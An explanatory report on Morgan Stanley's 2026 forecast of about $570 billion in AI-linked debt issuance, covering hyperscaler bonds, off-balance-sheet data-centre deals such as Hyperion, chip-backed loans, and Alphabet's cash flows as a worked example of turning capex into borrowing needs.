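# Morgan Stanley's forecast of about $570 billion in AI-linked debt issuance for 2026

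## What Morgan Stanley forecast, and the terms needed to read it

In June 2026 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that companies around the world would sell nearly $570 billion of debt tied to artificial intelligence that year, more than double the 2025 total. The money goes mainly to data centres and the chips inside them. Much of the borrowing comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. The term usually covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and some counts add Oracle.

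Reuters reported the forecast on 10 June in *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (Ajmera, 2026), which summarised the bank's research in a few bullet points. Companies had sold nearly $236 billion of AI-linked debt by 31 May, four times as much as in the same months of 2025. Reuters gave no total for 2025, but it described the $570 billion forecast as "more than double" that total, which must therefore be below about $285 billion.

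Morgan Stanley expected debt sales to pick up in the second half of the year and linked this to capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. It expected Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend a combined $700 billion in 2026, and hyperscaler capex to pass $1 trillion in 2027. Presumably the companies would raise some of the money for 2027 in advance.

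The bank also said that hyperscalers were borrowing more in currencies other than the dollar to reach more investors. *The New AI Credit Playbook* (Tirupattur, 2026) lists bond sales in euros, sterling, Swiss francs, yen and Canadian dollars. By May, only about 55% of Alphabet's bond debt was in dollars, according to Bloomberg data in Swissinfo's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*. The word "global" in the forecast therefore matters, because a tally of dollar bonds alone would miss much of what Alphabet sold.

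According to the Reuters summary, chip financing was moving towards shorter deals that the borrower repays in instalments, with no large sum due at the end. The bank also thought bond prices were, for the moment, responding mostly to how much new debt investors expected, while the economic backdrop remained strong.

### The public evidence for the number

Morgan Stanley sends its research notes to clients and has not published this one. The available sources, which give slightly different accounts, are the Reuters summary and the transcripts of *Thoughts on the Market*, a podcast in which the bank's strategists discuss their research.

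A week before the Reuters report, Vishy Tirupattur, the bank's chief fixed income strategist, said on the podcast that the first five months of the year had brought over $200 billion of "public" AI-related issuance, which is consistent with the $236 billion figure. Eight days after the Reuters report, *Inside the AI Debt Surge* (Campbell and Patkar, 2026) put issuance so far at close to $250 billion. Vishwas Patkar, who heads the bank's US corporate credit strategy, expected that number to double, giving a lower full-year forecast of "about $500 billion of total AI debt financing for 2026".

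The difference is $70 billion, or about an eighth of the larger figure. Rounding is the most likely explanation, since Patkar was speaking aloud and doubling a round number, and even Reuters gave the total in its headline only as more than $500 billion. But the figures in the note and the podcast may also cover slightly different things, and the bank has not publicly explained the difference. In late August, Tirupattur (2026) said in *Shifts in Credit Markets for the AI Buildout* that AI-related issuance would remain substantial and might have to grow further, but gave no new total. Readers can therefore check the forecast against either the nearly $570 billion that a news agency took from the bank's research or the roughly $500 billion that the bank's own strategist gave in public.

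Reuters did not report how the bank defined AI-related debt either. Broadly, AI-linked debt means bonds, loans and asset-backed securities (which pay investors from a pool of assets or rents) that companies use to finance AI data centres, chips and related equipment. Each forecaster defines the term differently, and it can also include a company's general borrowing if the forecaster attributes that borrowing to AI.

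### Terms for reading a debt figure

Issuance is the face value of the new debt that borrowers sell in a given period, whereas debt outstanding is the total they still owe on a given day. Oracle had about $95 billion of long-term debt outstanding at the end of August 2025 and sold $18 billion of bonds in September, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). Only the $18 billion counts toward September's issuance.

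Issuance can also be gross or net. If a company sells $10 billion of new bonds and uses $4 billion of the proceeds to pay off old ones, its gross issuance is $10 billion and its net issuance is $6 billion, the amount by which its debt has grown. Most corporate bond sales in 2025 replaced existing debt, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2025), and Oracle kept the option of using part of its $18 billion to repay debt.

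The $570 billion is almost certainly a gross figure. "Issuance" without a qualifier normally means gross issuance, and Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026) describes an earlier Morgan Stanley forecast for 2026 in gross terms. That forecast covered the US investment-grade market, with $400 billion coming from hyperscalers and related infrastructure, so it is not an earlier version of the $570 billion figure. Because some new debt refinances old debt, the stock of AI-linked debt would grow by less than $570 billion over the year. For most hyperscalers, though not Oracle, gross and net issuance should be fairly close, because companies that started with little debt have little to refinance.

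Rating agencies grade debt by how likely the borrower is to default. Debt rated BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or higher is investment grade. Anything lower is high yield, or "junk", and pays more interest because default is more likely. The four big hyperscalers have average ratings of roughly AA, well within investment grade. TeraWulf, a little-known cryptocurrency miner that turned to data centres, sold junk bonds with a financial backstop from Google.

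Unsecured debt is backed by the borrower's general promise to pay rather than by a particular asset. Alphabet describes its notes in a prospectus as "senior unsecured obligations", so if it stopped paying, the holders would have a claim on the company but no specific building to seize. Secured debt gives the lender a claim on a specific asset. Data-centre asset-backed securities, for example, are backed by sites that their owners have already built, connected to power and leased out. Investors in these securities have to assess the buildings and their tenants, rather than a company as a whole, as they would with an Alphabet bond.

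Secured debt is not necessarily safer than unsecured debt. In 2026 the AA-rated hyperscalers borrowed mostly without security, while much of the high-yield borrowing was project finance, which is secured on a single project and repaid from its income. In these cases the project was often an unfinished data centre.

### Why the borrowing was news

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compares the four hyperscalers and Oracle with other American companies. The five firms had long carried much less debt relative to their assets than the others, and had paid for investment with cash from their businesses.

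In August 2025, Morgan Stanley strategists Tirupattur and Patkar (2025) described AI capex up to then as "largely self-funded" in *How Credit Markets Could Finance AI’s Trillion Dollar Gap*. They saw that outside money would have to play a larger part, but still assumed that technology companies would hesitate to borrow heavily so early, because debt-funded investment might look bad for shareholder returns.

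The hesitation did not last long. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds the next month, in six parts that included a rare 40-year bond, and orders peaked at nearly $88 billion. At the end of October Meta sold $30 billion and drew $125 billion of orders, the most ever for a high-grade US bond sale. Its shares fell by as much as 14% on the day of the sale, partly because stock investors reacted badly to its spending plans. Alphabet followed in early November with two simultaneous offerings, one of $17.5 billion and one of €6.5 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering* (2025). Accounts of the sale differ because there were two offerings; Semafor's *Amazon raises $15B in latest Big Tech bond sale* (2025) gives $25 billion for the pair. Amazon sold $15 billion on 17 November, its first bond offering in three years according to Axios' *Google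 and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree to fund AI ambitions* (2026).

*Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025) cites a Bank of America research note dated 17 November. The bank counted $121 billion of debt issued by the five companies since the start of the year, more than four times their annual average of $28 billion over the previous five years.

It is less clear that all of them had to borrow. Oracle did, because its cash flow turned negative in 2025 for the first time since 1992. But Bank of America's analysts argued in December 2025 that the group could still cover capex with cash in the near term, and was borrowing for flexibility and a lower cost of capital, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026 that position looked harder to defend. Quartz (2026) reported a UBS estimate that hyperscaler capex would take up close to 100% of operating cash flow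 in 2026, against a ten-year average of 40%.

So the four richer companies began borrowing at least partly by choice, and rising capex was making it a necessity. Issuance is harder to forecast when borrowing is a choice, because a company can put off a bond sale for a few months if it dislikes the price. The year's total can then fall short of the forecast even if no data centre is cancelled.

### Morgan Stanley's own business in AI debt

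Morgan Stanley also earns fees in the market it was forecasting. Between October and mid-December 2025 it led or co-led about $65 billion of corporate bond deals for data centres and other AI investments, more than any other large US bank, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Climbs Debt Rankings as Go-To Bank for AI Bonanza* (2025, republished by Advisor Perspectives). In October the bank arranged more than $27 billion of debt for a separate company set up to fund Hyperion, Meta's data centre in rural Louisiana. This arrangement kept the borrowing off Meta's balance sheet. The bank also helped run Meta's $30 billion bond sale and brought TeraWulf's junk bonds to market.

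The $65 billion is the size of the deals, some of which Morgan Stanley shared with other banks, and the fees are a small fraction of it. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Tops Investment-Banking Forecast on Debt Haul* (2026) puts the bank's revenue from underwriting all kinds of debt, not just AI-linked debt, at $785 million in the last quarter of 2025. That was up 93% on a year earlier and made up about a third of its investment-banking fees for the quarter. The whole firm took in $70.6 billion in 2025, according to Euromoney's *The world’s best investment bank 2026*. AI debt was a fast-growing business for Morgan Stanley, but the firm did not depend on it.

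Morgan Stanley still has a conflict of interest. A very large forecast could persuade investors that they shouldn't ignore AI debt and companies that their rivals are already borrowing, which would help a bank that sells debt-issuance services. But there isn't much sign that this inflated the number. The bank's strategists had previously underestimated AI spending. Tirupattur said in June that its scale and speed had exceeded their expectations "by a wide margin". In the accompanying advice, Patkar also warned that the volume of new bonds would eventually test how much the investment-grade market could absorb, and that those bonds could do worse than other risky assets. The bank also had its own money at stake, and in late 2025 it considered transferring some of its data-centre exposure to others.

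An arranger also hears about deals before the public does, which should make its forecast better informed. Its role is more of a concern when it decides whether a chipmaker's bond or a cloud company's general borrowing counts as AI-related. A broad definition raises the total without making any single entry false. The client note is private, so outsiders can't check the list of deals to see how broad the bank's definition was.

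## Which borrowing the forecast counts

Morgan Stanley's podcasts are the closest thing to a public list of the debt it counts. On 18 June, Campbell and Patkar went through the AI debt market type by type and gave rough dollar figures for the largest parts. They may have discussed types of debt that the total excludes, so the list is only a guide to the bank's definition, but their figures are enough to reconstruct most of the total.

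### Bonds from hyperscalers and chipmakers

Most of the debt is also the simplest kind, unsecured bonds from hyperscalers. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds are the main buyers. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, puts their holdings at about $520 billion in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

Default is a remote risk. Patkar ranked the hyperscalers among the most creditworthy companies the bond market has seen. The larger risk is oversupply, which would force new bonds to offer higher yields and lower the price of existing ones.

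In *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, Morgan Stanley's Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025) assumed that the market would be "full" once a technology company owed about as much as AT&T or Comcast, which each had more than $80 billion of bonds in the main US index. By 3 June 2026, Tirupattur was saying on a podcast that some hyperscalers had borrowed far more than the largest telecoms companies.

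Chipmakers sell the same kind of bond. Patkar mentioned "semiconductor names" but gave no amount. Farran (2026) reports in *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* that Nvidia alone sold $25 billion of high-grade bonds in June. A chipmaker's income depends on its customers' AI budgets, so an investor who owns both Nvidia and Meta bonds is less diversified than it may seem.

### Hyperion and other privately arranged deals

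Patkar's investment-grade list also included "private style data center deals". The best-known example is Hyperion, Meta's two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana.

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture is building the campus for about $27 billion, which covers the buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not the chips.

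Nearly all the money came from debt. A special-purpose company called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds. CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* lists them as maturing in May 2049 with a coupon of just over 6.5%. PIMCO, a large American bond manager, bought most of them for its funds and clients, according to its lawyers at Clifford Chance (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion.

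Meta will rent the whole campus once it is finished, and the rent will pay the interest and gradually repay the principal. But Meta committed to only four years at first, with options to extend, and a four-year lease is thin support for a bond that lasts until 2049. So Meta added a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves in that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays cash towards the difference, up to a cap. Suppose the agreed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth only $15 billion. Meta would then owe $5 billion, if the cap allowed it. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

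The guarantee makes the bonds close to Meta debt. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta, according to The Information. Bondholders could still lose money if Meta leaves, the campus is hard to lease to another tenant, and the capped payment does not cover what they are owed.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimated that this arrangement cost Meta 1.2 percentage points more than ordinary Meta bonds would have, according to Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). On the $27.3 billion of bonds, that is initially about $330 million a year. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that the bonds also rose about 10 points when trading began. That gave the buyers a paper gain of about $2.7 billion.

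In return, Meta kept the debt off its balance sheet, although it discloses a maximum exposure of $45.95 billion to the venture. Its auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but flagged it as an especially difficult judgement. Moody's has since argued that the accounting does not match the economics of the deal, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

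A tally of debt raised for AI data centres should include the Hyperion deal, but a tally of bonds issued by Meta would miss it. The debt was sold in October 2025, so it belongs in the 2025 total that Morgan Stanley expected to more than double. If the bank counted it, the deal made up roughly a tenth of that 2025 total.

Similar deals followed in 2026. On 1 May the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of secured notes for a Michigan campus that Oracle has leased in full. Meta has also announced a venture with BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso.

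### Former crypto miners and neoclouds

A Bitcoin miner that wants to become a data-centre landlord has a great advantage because its site already has power. Projects that joined the US grid in 2022 had waited five years from their first request, according to research that Patkar and colleagues cite. A miner with a working connection can therefore offer a data centre much sooner than a developer that still has to request a connection.

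The miner usually borrows through project finance in the high-yield market. Lenders get more contractual protection than usual for high-yield debt, which they need because many of the borrowers are new to the bond market and have built little before. Construction delays are the main risk. A financially stronger company sometimes backs the lease to lower the interest rate, as Google did for TeraWulf.

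Campbell and Patkar put this part of the market at about $40 billion "this year", up from effectively nothing in autumn 2025, and expected another $20 billion by the end of 2026.

Those figures probably include borrowing by neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Some of them sell unsecured high-yield bonds, though Patkar described the amounts as relatively small. CoreWeave sold $2 billion of five-year bonds in May 2025 at a yield of 9.25%, when investment-grade companies were paying about 5%. Buyers were relying on CoreWeave's customers to keep renting, and had a weaker claim than some other lenders because CoreWeave had already borrowed against many of its chips through separate companies.

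### Securities backed by working data centres

Developers with working data centres can sell asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). Patkar and colleagues expected ABS to suit developers with many sites and tenants, and CMBS to suit a single large campus with one or a few hyperscaler tenants.

Developers use these markets because their tenants are often more creditworthy than they are. Most developers would probably not get an investment-grade rating on their own, yet the average cost of data-centre ABS since 2022 had been around 5.5%, close to what investment-grade companies paid. Insurers are important buyers of the debt.

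Investors in these securities mostly avoid construction risk, although one CMBS deal in 2025 financed an unfinished site. They worry more about empty space and refinancing. A data centre can last more than 20 years, but many ABS are due for refinancing after about five. If demand for computing is weak at that point, the owner may struggle to replace the debt.

Campbell expected about $30 billion of data-centre securitisations in 2026, close to the $27 billion the bank had forecast in July 2025. The bank estimated this market far more accurately than it did hyperscaler bonds.

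### Loans secured on chips

In Morgan Stanley's *AI's $3 Trillion Question* (2026), Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at the bank, explained that chips account for more than half the cost of a large AI site. The bank had assumed that companies would pay for the chips entirely with equity. By June, Tirupattur was describing chip financing through syndicated loans, which banks arrange and sell to many investors, and private asset-based lending. He expected asset-backed securities to follow.

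CoreWeave was an early borrower in this market. In 2023 and 2024 it set up special-purpose companies that borrowed against chips and other equipment from lenders led by Blackstone and Magnetar. Chicago Booth cites Hepp's estimate that specialist computing companies have now borrowed about $35 billion in this way.

A single deal in June 2026 was as large as that whole estimate. Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to the AI developer Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall. Because of this promise, the senior lenders accepted an interest rate close to Broadcom's own, while the junior lenders depend on the value of the chips.

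Hepp points out that lenders would most likely need this guarantee if demand for AI computing collapsed, which is when a maker of AI chips would be least able to pay. Used chips would also be hard to sell then, because several AI companies might be getting rid of them at once.

Lenders can protect themselves by getting their money back sooner. Patkar and colleagues put a chip's useful life at four to eight years and a data centre's at more than 20. Hyperion's bonds can therefore run for over 23 years, but a lender with chips as collateral would want full repayment in perhaps five. This probably explains the shift to shorter chip loans that Ajmera reported from the bank's research. By repaying in instalments, the borrower also avoids the refinancing problem that worries ABS investors.

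Faster repayment can increase issuance even when total debt stays the same. For example, two companies might each borrow $10 billion and want to keep owing that amount, perhaps because they replace equipment as it wears out. One uses 20-year loans and the other five-year loans. Both repay principal in equal annual instalments and immediately reborrow each instalment on the same terms.

| New borrowing, $ billion | 20-year loans | Five-year loans |
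|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| End of year 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| End of year 2 | 0.53 | 2.40 |
| End of year 3 | 0.55 | 2.88 |
| End of year 4 | 0.58 | 3.46 |
| Total issuance | 12.16 | 20.74 |
| Debt outstanding | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The annual amounts rise because each replacement loan soon needs repaying too. After four years, the second company has issued 70% more debt than the first, but both owe the same amount. The effect disappears if a company does not borrow again.

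This effect also takes time to build up. In the table, both companies issue the same amount at the start. The move to shorter chip loans was still new in 2026, so it can explain very little of the $570 billion, but it could inflate issuance figures for later years.

### Adding up the parts

The table below compares Campbell and Patkar's figures for each type of debt with their total of "close to $250 billion" for the year so far. They gave only a full-year forecast for securitised debt, so the table includes five and a half months' worth of that forecast, on the assumption that issuance is even through the year.

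| Type of debt | Amount, $ billion | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds in dollars | 100 | Lower bound ("north of") |
| Hyperscaler bonds in other currencies | 50 | Lower bound ("north of") |
| High yield | 40 | Approximate; may include sales from late 2025 |
| Data-centre ABS and CMBS | 14 | Estimate from the full-year forecast of about 30 |
| Subtotal | 204 | |
| Everything else | 46 | Remainder |
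| Total | 250 | Approximate ("close to") |

The named parts add up to about four-fifths of the total. Some of the remaining $46 billion must be hyperscaler bonds in excess of the two lower bounds. The rest would be chipmakers' bonds, investment-grade deals like the one in Michigan, and whatever chip loans the bank counts.

PIMCO's figures from May help to fill the gap. It counted about $136 billion of new hyperscaler debt that qualified for bond indices, plus $58 billion tied to data centres across investment grade and high yield. Subtracting Morgan Stanley's $40 billion of high yield from the $58 billion leaves about $18 billion for investment-grade data-centre deals. If the $136 billion was all in dollars, the hyperscalers' dollar bonds would add another $36 billion to the table. The $18 billion and $36 billion together would more than close the gap, though the two firms used different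 dates and probably different definitions.

The cutoff date for the $250 billion is also uncertain. AI Brief's *Reuters links the AI buildout to pressure in Treasury markets* (2026), a short news summary, reports that Morgan Stanley was using the same figure by 4 June. Patkar may therefore have rounded up the $236 billion from the end of May, without adding sales from the first half of June.

For the full year, the bank expected about $60 billion of high-yield debt and $30 billion of securitised debt. This leaves about $480 billion of the $570 billion for investment-grade bonds and any loans outside those two groups. For the rest of the year, these bonds and loans account for about $284 billion of the remaining $320 billion, or nearly nine-tenths. If crypto miners sold only half the high-yield debt that the bank expected in the second half, the total would fall by just $10 billion, far less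 than if hyperscalers postponed a few bonds.

The breakdown also helps in choosing between the bank's two full-year totals. Its earlier forecast for the US investment-grade market, reported by Cambridge Associates, included $400 billion from hyperscalers and related infrastructure. Adding $60 billion of high yield, $30 billion of securitised debt and the $50 billion already sold in other currencies brings the total to $540 billion. That is below $570 billion but above the "about $500 billion" that Patkar gave on the podcast. Unless the bank had cut its investment-grade forecast by June, $570 billion looks like its considered estimate.

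### What the bank has left unclear

On 3 June Tirupattur called the issuance he was counting "public", which suggests that he excluded private loans, those negotiated directly with a fund or insurer. Two weeks later Patkar referred to "total AI debt financing", which sounds broader.

The narrower reading fits the figures better. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply about $800 billion for data centres over four years, or $200 billion a year on average. At that rate, private credit would supply about $83 billion in five months. But the unexplained remainder in the table is only $46 billion, and some of that must be public bonds.

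The line between public and private debt is not always clear. Hyperion's bonds came from a private offering, yet they have a rating and investors trade them. The $35 billion Anthropic deal is harder to classify, and whether it is counted would change the full-year total by about 6%.

A gross count of debt issuance includes refinancing. Equinix, a data-centre owner, told investors in June 2025 that it planned to raise $16 billion over five years, half of it to replace old debt, and all $16 billion would count. Securitisation can also cause debt on the same building to be counted twice, first when the developer takes out a construction loan and again when it sells asset-backed securities to repay that loan. Morgan Stanley has not said whether it removes such overlaps, but many would not arise if it leaves out private construction loans.

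Companies often say in bond documents that the money is for "general corporate purposes", which keeps their options open. A more specific purpose would still show little about whether the borrowing funds AI, because a company can spend the bond money on share buybacks and use the cash it saves to build a data centre. Patkar spoke simply of "hyperscaler debt", so the bank probably counts these companies' bonds in full without trying to trace the money.

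This shortcut works less well for companies with other large businesses. Farran groups SpaceX's $25 billion sale of high-grade bonds in June with the AI borrowing wave, but SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network. Borrowing for acquisitions is also hard to classify. Patkar and colleagues listed Cisco's $13.5 billion bond sale in 2024, which partly paid for the software company Splunk, as AI-related borrowing that did not directly fund data centres. It is unknown whether a deal like that would count towards the $570 billion.

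**Utilities.** Utilities borrow heavily to build the power stations and grid connections that data centres need. JPMorgan includes them in a broader measure of AI exposure, according to Hoffman's *Beyond AI tech*, an article for the debt-news service 9fin. Morgan Stanley's 2025 study left power out of its spending estimate and put the extra cost at $300 billion or more.

Morgan Stanley almost certainly doesn't count every utility bond as AI-linked debt. Its total of $236 billion for January to May 2026 was four times the amount a year earlier, which implies about $59 billion for the same months of 2025. Utilities sold $162.5 billion of debt between January and 12 November 2025, by 9fin's count. At an even pace, they would have sold about $78 billion by the end of May, more than the bank's entire $59 billion. The bank could still be counting a few utility bonds that pay for power at particular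 data centres.

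## How spending plans become a borrowing forecast

Morgan Stanley has not published the model behind its $570 billion forecast, but its strategists have described their general approach publicly since July 2025. They estimate capital spending, subtract the cash that companies generate and are willing to spend on it, and divide the rest among bonds, loans, private credit and other outside funding.

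For a single company, that logic comes down to two sums. They are a reconstruction from the bank's public statements, not its own equations.

*Financing gap = capex − (operating cash flow − payouts to shareholders and staff − acquisitions and other investments)*

*New debt = financing gap − new shares − other outside money + cash added to reserves + old debt repaid*

Operating cash flow is what a business brings in from customers after paying its running costs, but before capex. Dollar for dollar, extra capex widens the gap and extra operating cash flow narrows it. Payouts and acquisitions also widen the gap because they use cash that could have paid for data centres. They are the easiest items to cut, so the amount they add depends on how much a company is willing to reduce them.

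A company needs to issue less debt if it sells new shares or raises other outside money, such as a partner's investment or a private loan that the forecaster does not count. Adding to cash reserves and repaying old debt both increase gross issuance.

A hyperscaler that leases a data centre has lower capex, but the landlord usually borrows to build it, and that debt may also count as AI-linked. Leasing therefore mainly shifts borrowing to the landlord and has less effect on the total. PIMCO (2026) counted $822 billion in hyperscaler lease commitments that were not yet on the companies' balance sheets, compared with $675 billion at the end of February. Tyler said on a Morgan Stanley podcast in March that the big companies spend their cash mostly on chips and split construction between capex and leases.

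### The $1.5 trillion gap

In July 2025, Patkar and colleagues applied this approach worldwide. They expected $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres from 2025 to 2028, with $1.6 trillion for chips and servers and $1.3 trillion for everything else except power supply. They expected hyperscalers to pay for $1.4 trillion from their own cash, leaving a financing gap of $1.5 trillion, which the bank divided as follows.

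| Source of money, 2025–2028 | Amount, $ billion | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | 800 | What other credit markets were unlikely to supply |
| Private equity, venture capital, governments and others | 350 | Balancing figure |
| Investment-grade technology bonds | 200 | Judgement about companies' willingness to borrow |
| Data-centre ABS and CMBS | 150 | Year-by-year issuance forecast |

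The bank's equity analysts expected the hyperscalers to generate almost $3 trillion in cash over the four years and spend almost $1.6 trillion on capex. They could return about $550 billion to shareholders and still have some $700 billion left. Data centres that other companies and governments would pay for accounted for most of the gap, roughly $1.3 trillion.

The remaining $200 billion was hyperscaler bonds, and the calculation for this part was partly circular. The bank chose the $200 billion first, subtracted it from the hyperscalers' $1.6 trillion of capex, and assumed they would pay the other $1.4 trillion in cash. Because the bond forecast was an input, the calculation could not show that it was too low.

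Tirupattur and Patkar said the four largest hyperscalers could add more than $600 billion of debt without hurting their credit ratings. The bank cautiously assumed they would add only a third of that, since it expected them to be reluctant to borrow. But the figures in its own report were a good reason for them to borrow more: bonds cost about 5% a year, while yields on data centres leased from developers were usually in the high single digits or above.

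Patkar thought AI revenue could grow faster or slower than estimated, and that either might lead to more borrowing. Faster growth would make hyperscalers more willing to sell bonds, while slow growth might lead them to cut their own capex, leaving other companies to borrow more. But slow growth would increase borrowing only if the world still builds $2.9 trillion of data centres, which seems doubtful because the hyperscalers are also the developers' most important tenants.

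The bonds and securitised debt in the table come to $350 billion over four years, or less than $90 billion a year. By June 2026 the bank expected $570 billion of AI-linked debt in a single year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 2025 bond estimate covered only dollar bonds from large technology companies and counted net supply, but those differences are too small to explain a sixfold increase.

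### How the capex estimates changed

Capex explains much more of it. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend about $450 billion in each of 2026 and 2027. By 3 June 2026, Tirupattur's figures were $800 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027, which raised the two-year total from $900 billion to $2 trillion.

E*TRADE, the bank's online brokerage, adds a Morgan Stanley estimate of $1.4 trillion for 2028. On these numbers, five companies would spend $3.4 trillion over three years, which is more than the bank had earlier forecast for global data centre spending over four years.

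Other forecasters made similar revisions. In January 2026 the rating agency Moody's expected six companies to spend $500 billion that year, according to a Reuters article in The Standard (2026). By August its figure for the six largest was about $785 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. According to PIMCO, the average analyst forecast for five companies rose from about $480 billion at the start of the year to nearly $690 billion.

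| Estimate | Companies | 2026 capex, $ billion | 2027 capex, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, mid-2025 | 5 | 450 | 450 |
| Moody's, January 2026 | 6 | 500 | – |
| Analysts' average, from PIMCO, spring 2026 | 5 | 690 | 870 |
| Morgan Stanley, 3 June 2026 | 5 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Reuters report, 10 June 2026 | 4 | 700 | More than 1,000 |
| Moody's, August 2026 | 6 | 785 | Almost 1,000 |

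The $700 billion that Ajmera reported covers four companies, and Tirupattur's $800 billion covers five. Tirupattur did not name the fifth, but it is probably Oracle, whose spending would account for most of the difference.

Oracle's spending may not account for the full $100 billion difference. If the four companies spend $700 billion, the Moody's total leaves only about $85 billion for Oracle and CoreWeave together. The $700 billion may also be an older or narrower estimate. Tyler used that figure in March for the "cash CapEx" of some of the big companies, before they reported first-quarter results. It is unclear from Reuters' wording whether the number was the bank's own.

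Tirupattur linked the higher estimates to demand for computing. He cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to AI models, showing that weekly usage had risen from about 6 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) in early January to 28 trillion. This is only a rough guide to demand, because most people and companies use AI models without OpenRouter.

### Why $400 billion did not simply become $570 billion

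In December 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related debt sales would more than double to $400 billion in 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). That forecast and the $570 billion one six months later cover different debt, so the $170 billion difference can't be read as an increase in the bank's estimate.

Accounts also differ on what the $400 billion covers. The Standard's article describes it as hyperscaler bonds, while Cambridge Associates includes related infrastructure. GMT8 Press' *It is expected that the borrowing scale of ultra-large-scale cloud service providers* (2026) gives $165 billion as the comparable figure for 2025. It is a short, weak source, and its headline attributes the forecast to the Japanese bank Daiwa, but $165 billion is consistent with "more than double".

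Cambridge Associates also seems to be right about the scope, because the $165 billion is well above the $121 billion of hyperscaler bonds that Bank of America counted. The larger figure probably included other debt, such as the Hyperion bonds.

The June forecast covered an even wider range of debt. Bonds in other currencies, high-yield debt and securitised debt could account for about $140 billion of the $170 billion difference.

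The growth rates support the same conclusion. $400 billion is 2.4 times $165 billion. The bank's actual 2025 total on the wider definition is unknown, but if it was about $235 billion, then $570 billion is also 2.4 times the previous year's total, and the bank had not raised its forecast for growth.

Analysts raised their 2026 capex forecasts by about $200 billion between January and May, yet Morgan Stanley may have barely changed its borrowing forecast on a like-for-like basis. The bank has not explained why, but it may have expected higher cash flow to cover the extra spending, or its December forecast may already have assumed more capex than other analysts did.

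The $400 billion forecast is hard to explain by subtracting cash flow from capex. When Morgan Stanley published it, analysts expected the five companies to spend only about $480 billion on capex, which their operating cash flow could cover. The forecast makes sense only if the companies also wanted money for other purposes or for later years, or if related infrastructure made up a large part of the total. Alphabet's accounts illustrate what those other purposes can be.

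### Alphabet's cash in the first half of 2026

At the start of June 2026, Alphabet (2026) told investors it planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capex that year, about twice as much as in 2025. Its operating cash flow over the previous 12 months was $174 billion. At the midpoint of the plan, capex would exceed that cash flow by only $11 billion.

Alphabet raised far more than that. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly filing for the period to the end of June, gives the cash flows for the first half of the year.

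| Money in | $ billion | Money out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | Capex | 80.6 |
| New debt | 56.2 | Acquisitions | 33.7 |
| New shares | 49.6 | Investments in non-traded securities, net | 20.4 |
| Sales of stakes in subsidiaries | 3.8 | Employee share awards, mainly taxes | 12.1 |
| | | Dividends | 5.2 |
| | | Debt repaid | 5.3 |
| | | Other | 2.2 |
| | | Added to cash and traded securities | 35.0 |

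Alphabet's operating cash flow exceeded its capex of almost $81 billion by $4 billion. But the company also spent $17 billion on dividends and employee share awards and $54 billion on acquisitions and investments, including $29.5 billion for the cloud-security company Wiz. That left less than $14 billion of operating cash flow for capex, so the financing gap was $67 billion.

Alphabet raised $53 billion by issuing new shares and selling stakes in subsidiaries, which reduced its remaining need to about $14 billion. It borrowed $56 billion, about $42 billion more than that. It put $35 billion of the difference into cash and securities and used most of the rest to repay old debt.

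Alphabet had sold nearly all of the bonds before it sold shares in June, so it could not have relied on the share money when it borrowed. A forecaster who counts all of Alphabet's bonds as AI-linked may be including some of the money that went to Wiz.

### What a 10% change does

The next table applies the June plan to the full year, using operating cash flow for the previous 12 months as a stand-in for 2026. The last column assumes that dividends and employee share awards continue at their first-half pace, and that Alphabet makes no further acquisitions or investments.

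| Case | Capex, $ billion | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capex minus operating cash flow, $ billion | Full financing gap, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June plan | 185.0 | 174.0 | 11.0 | 100 |
| Capex 10% higher | 203.5 | 174.0 | 29.5 | 118 |
| Cash flow 10% lower | 185.0 | 156.6 | 28.4 | 117 |
| Both | 203.5 | 156.6 | 46.9 | 136 |
| Capex 10% lower | 166.5 | 174.0 | −7.5 | 81 |

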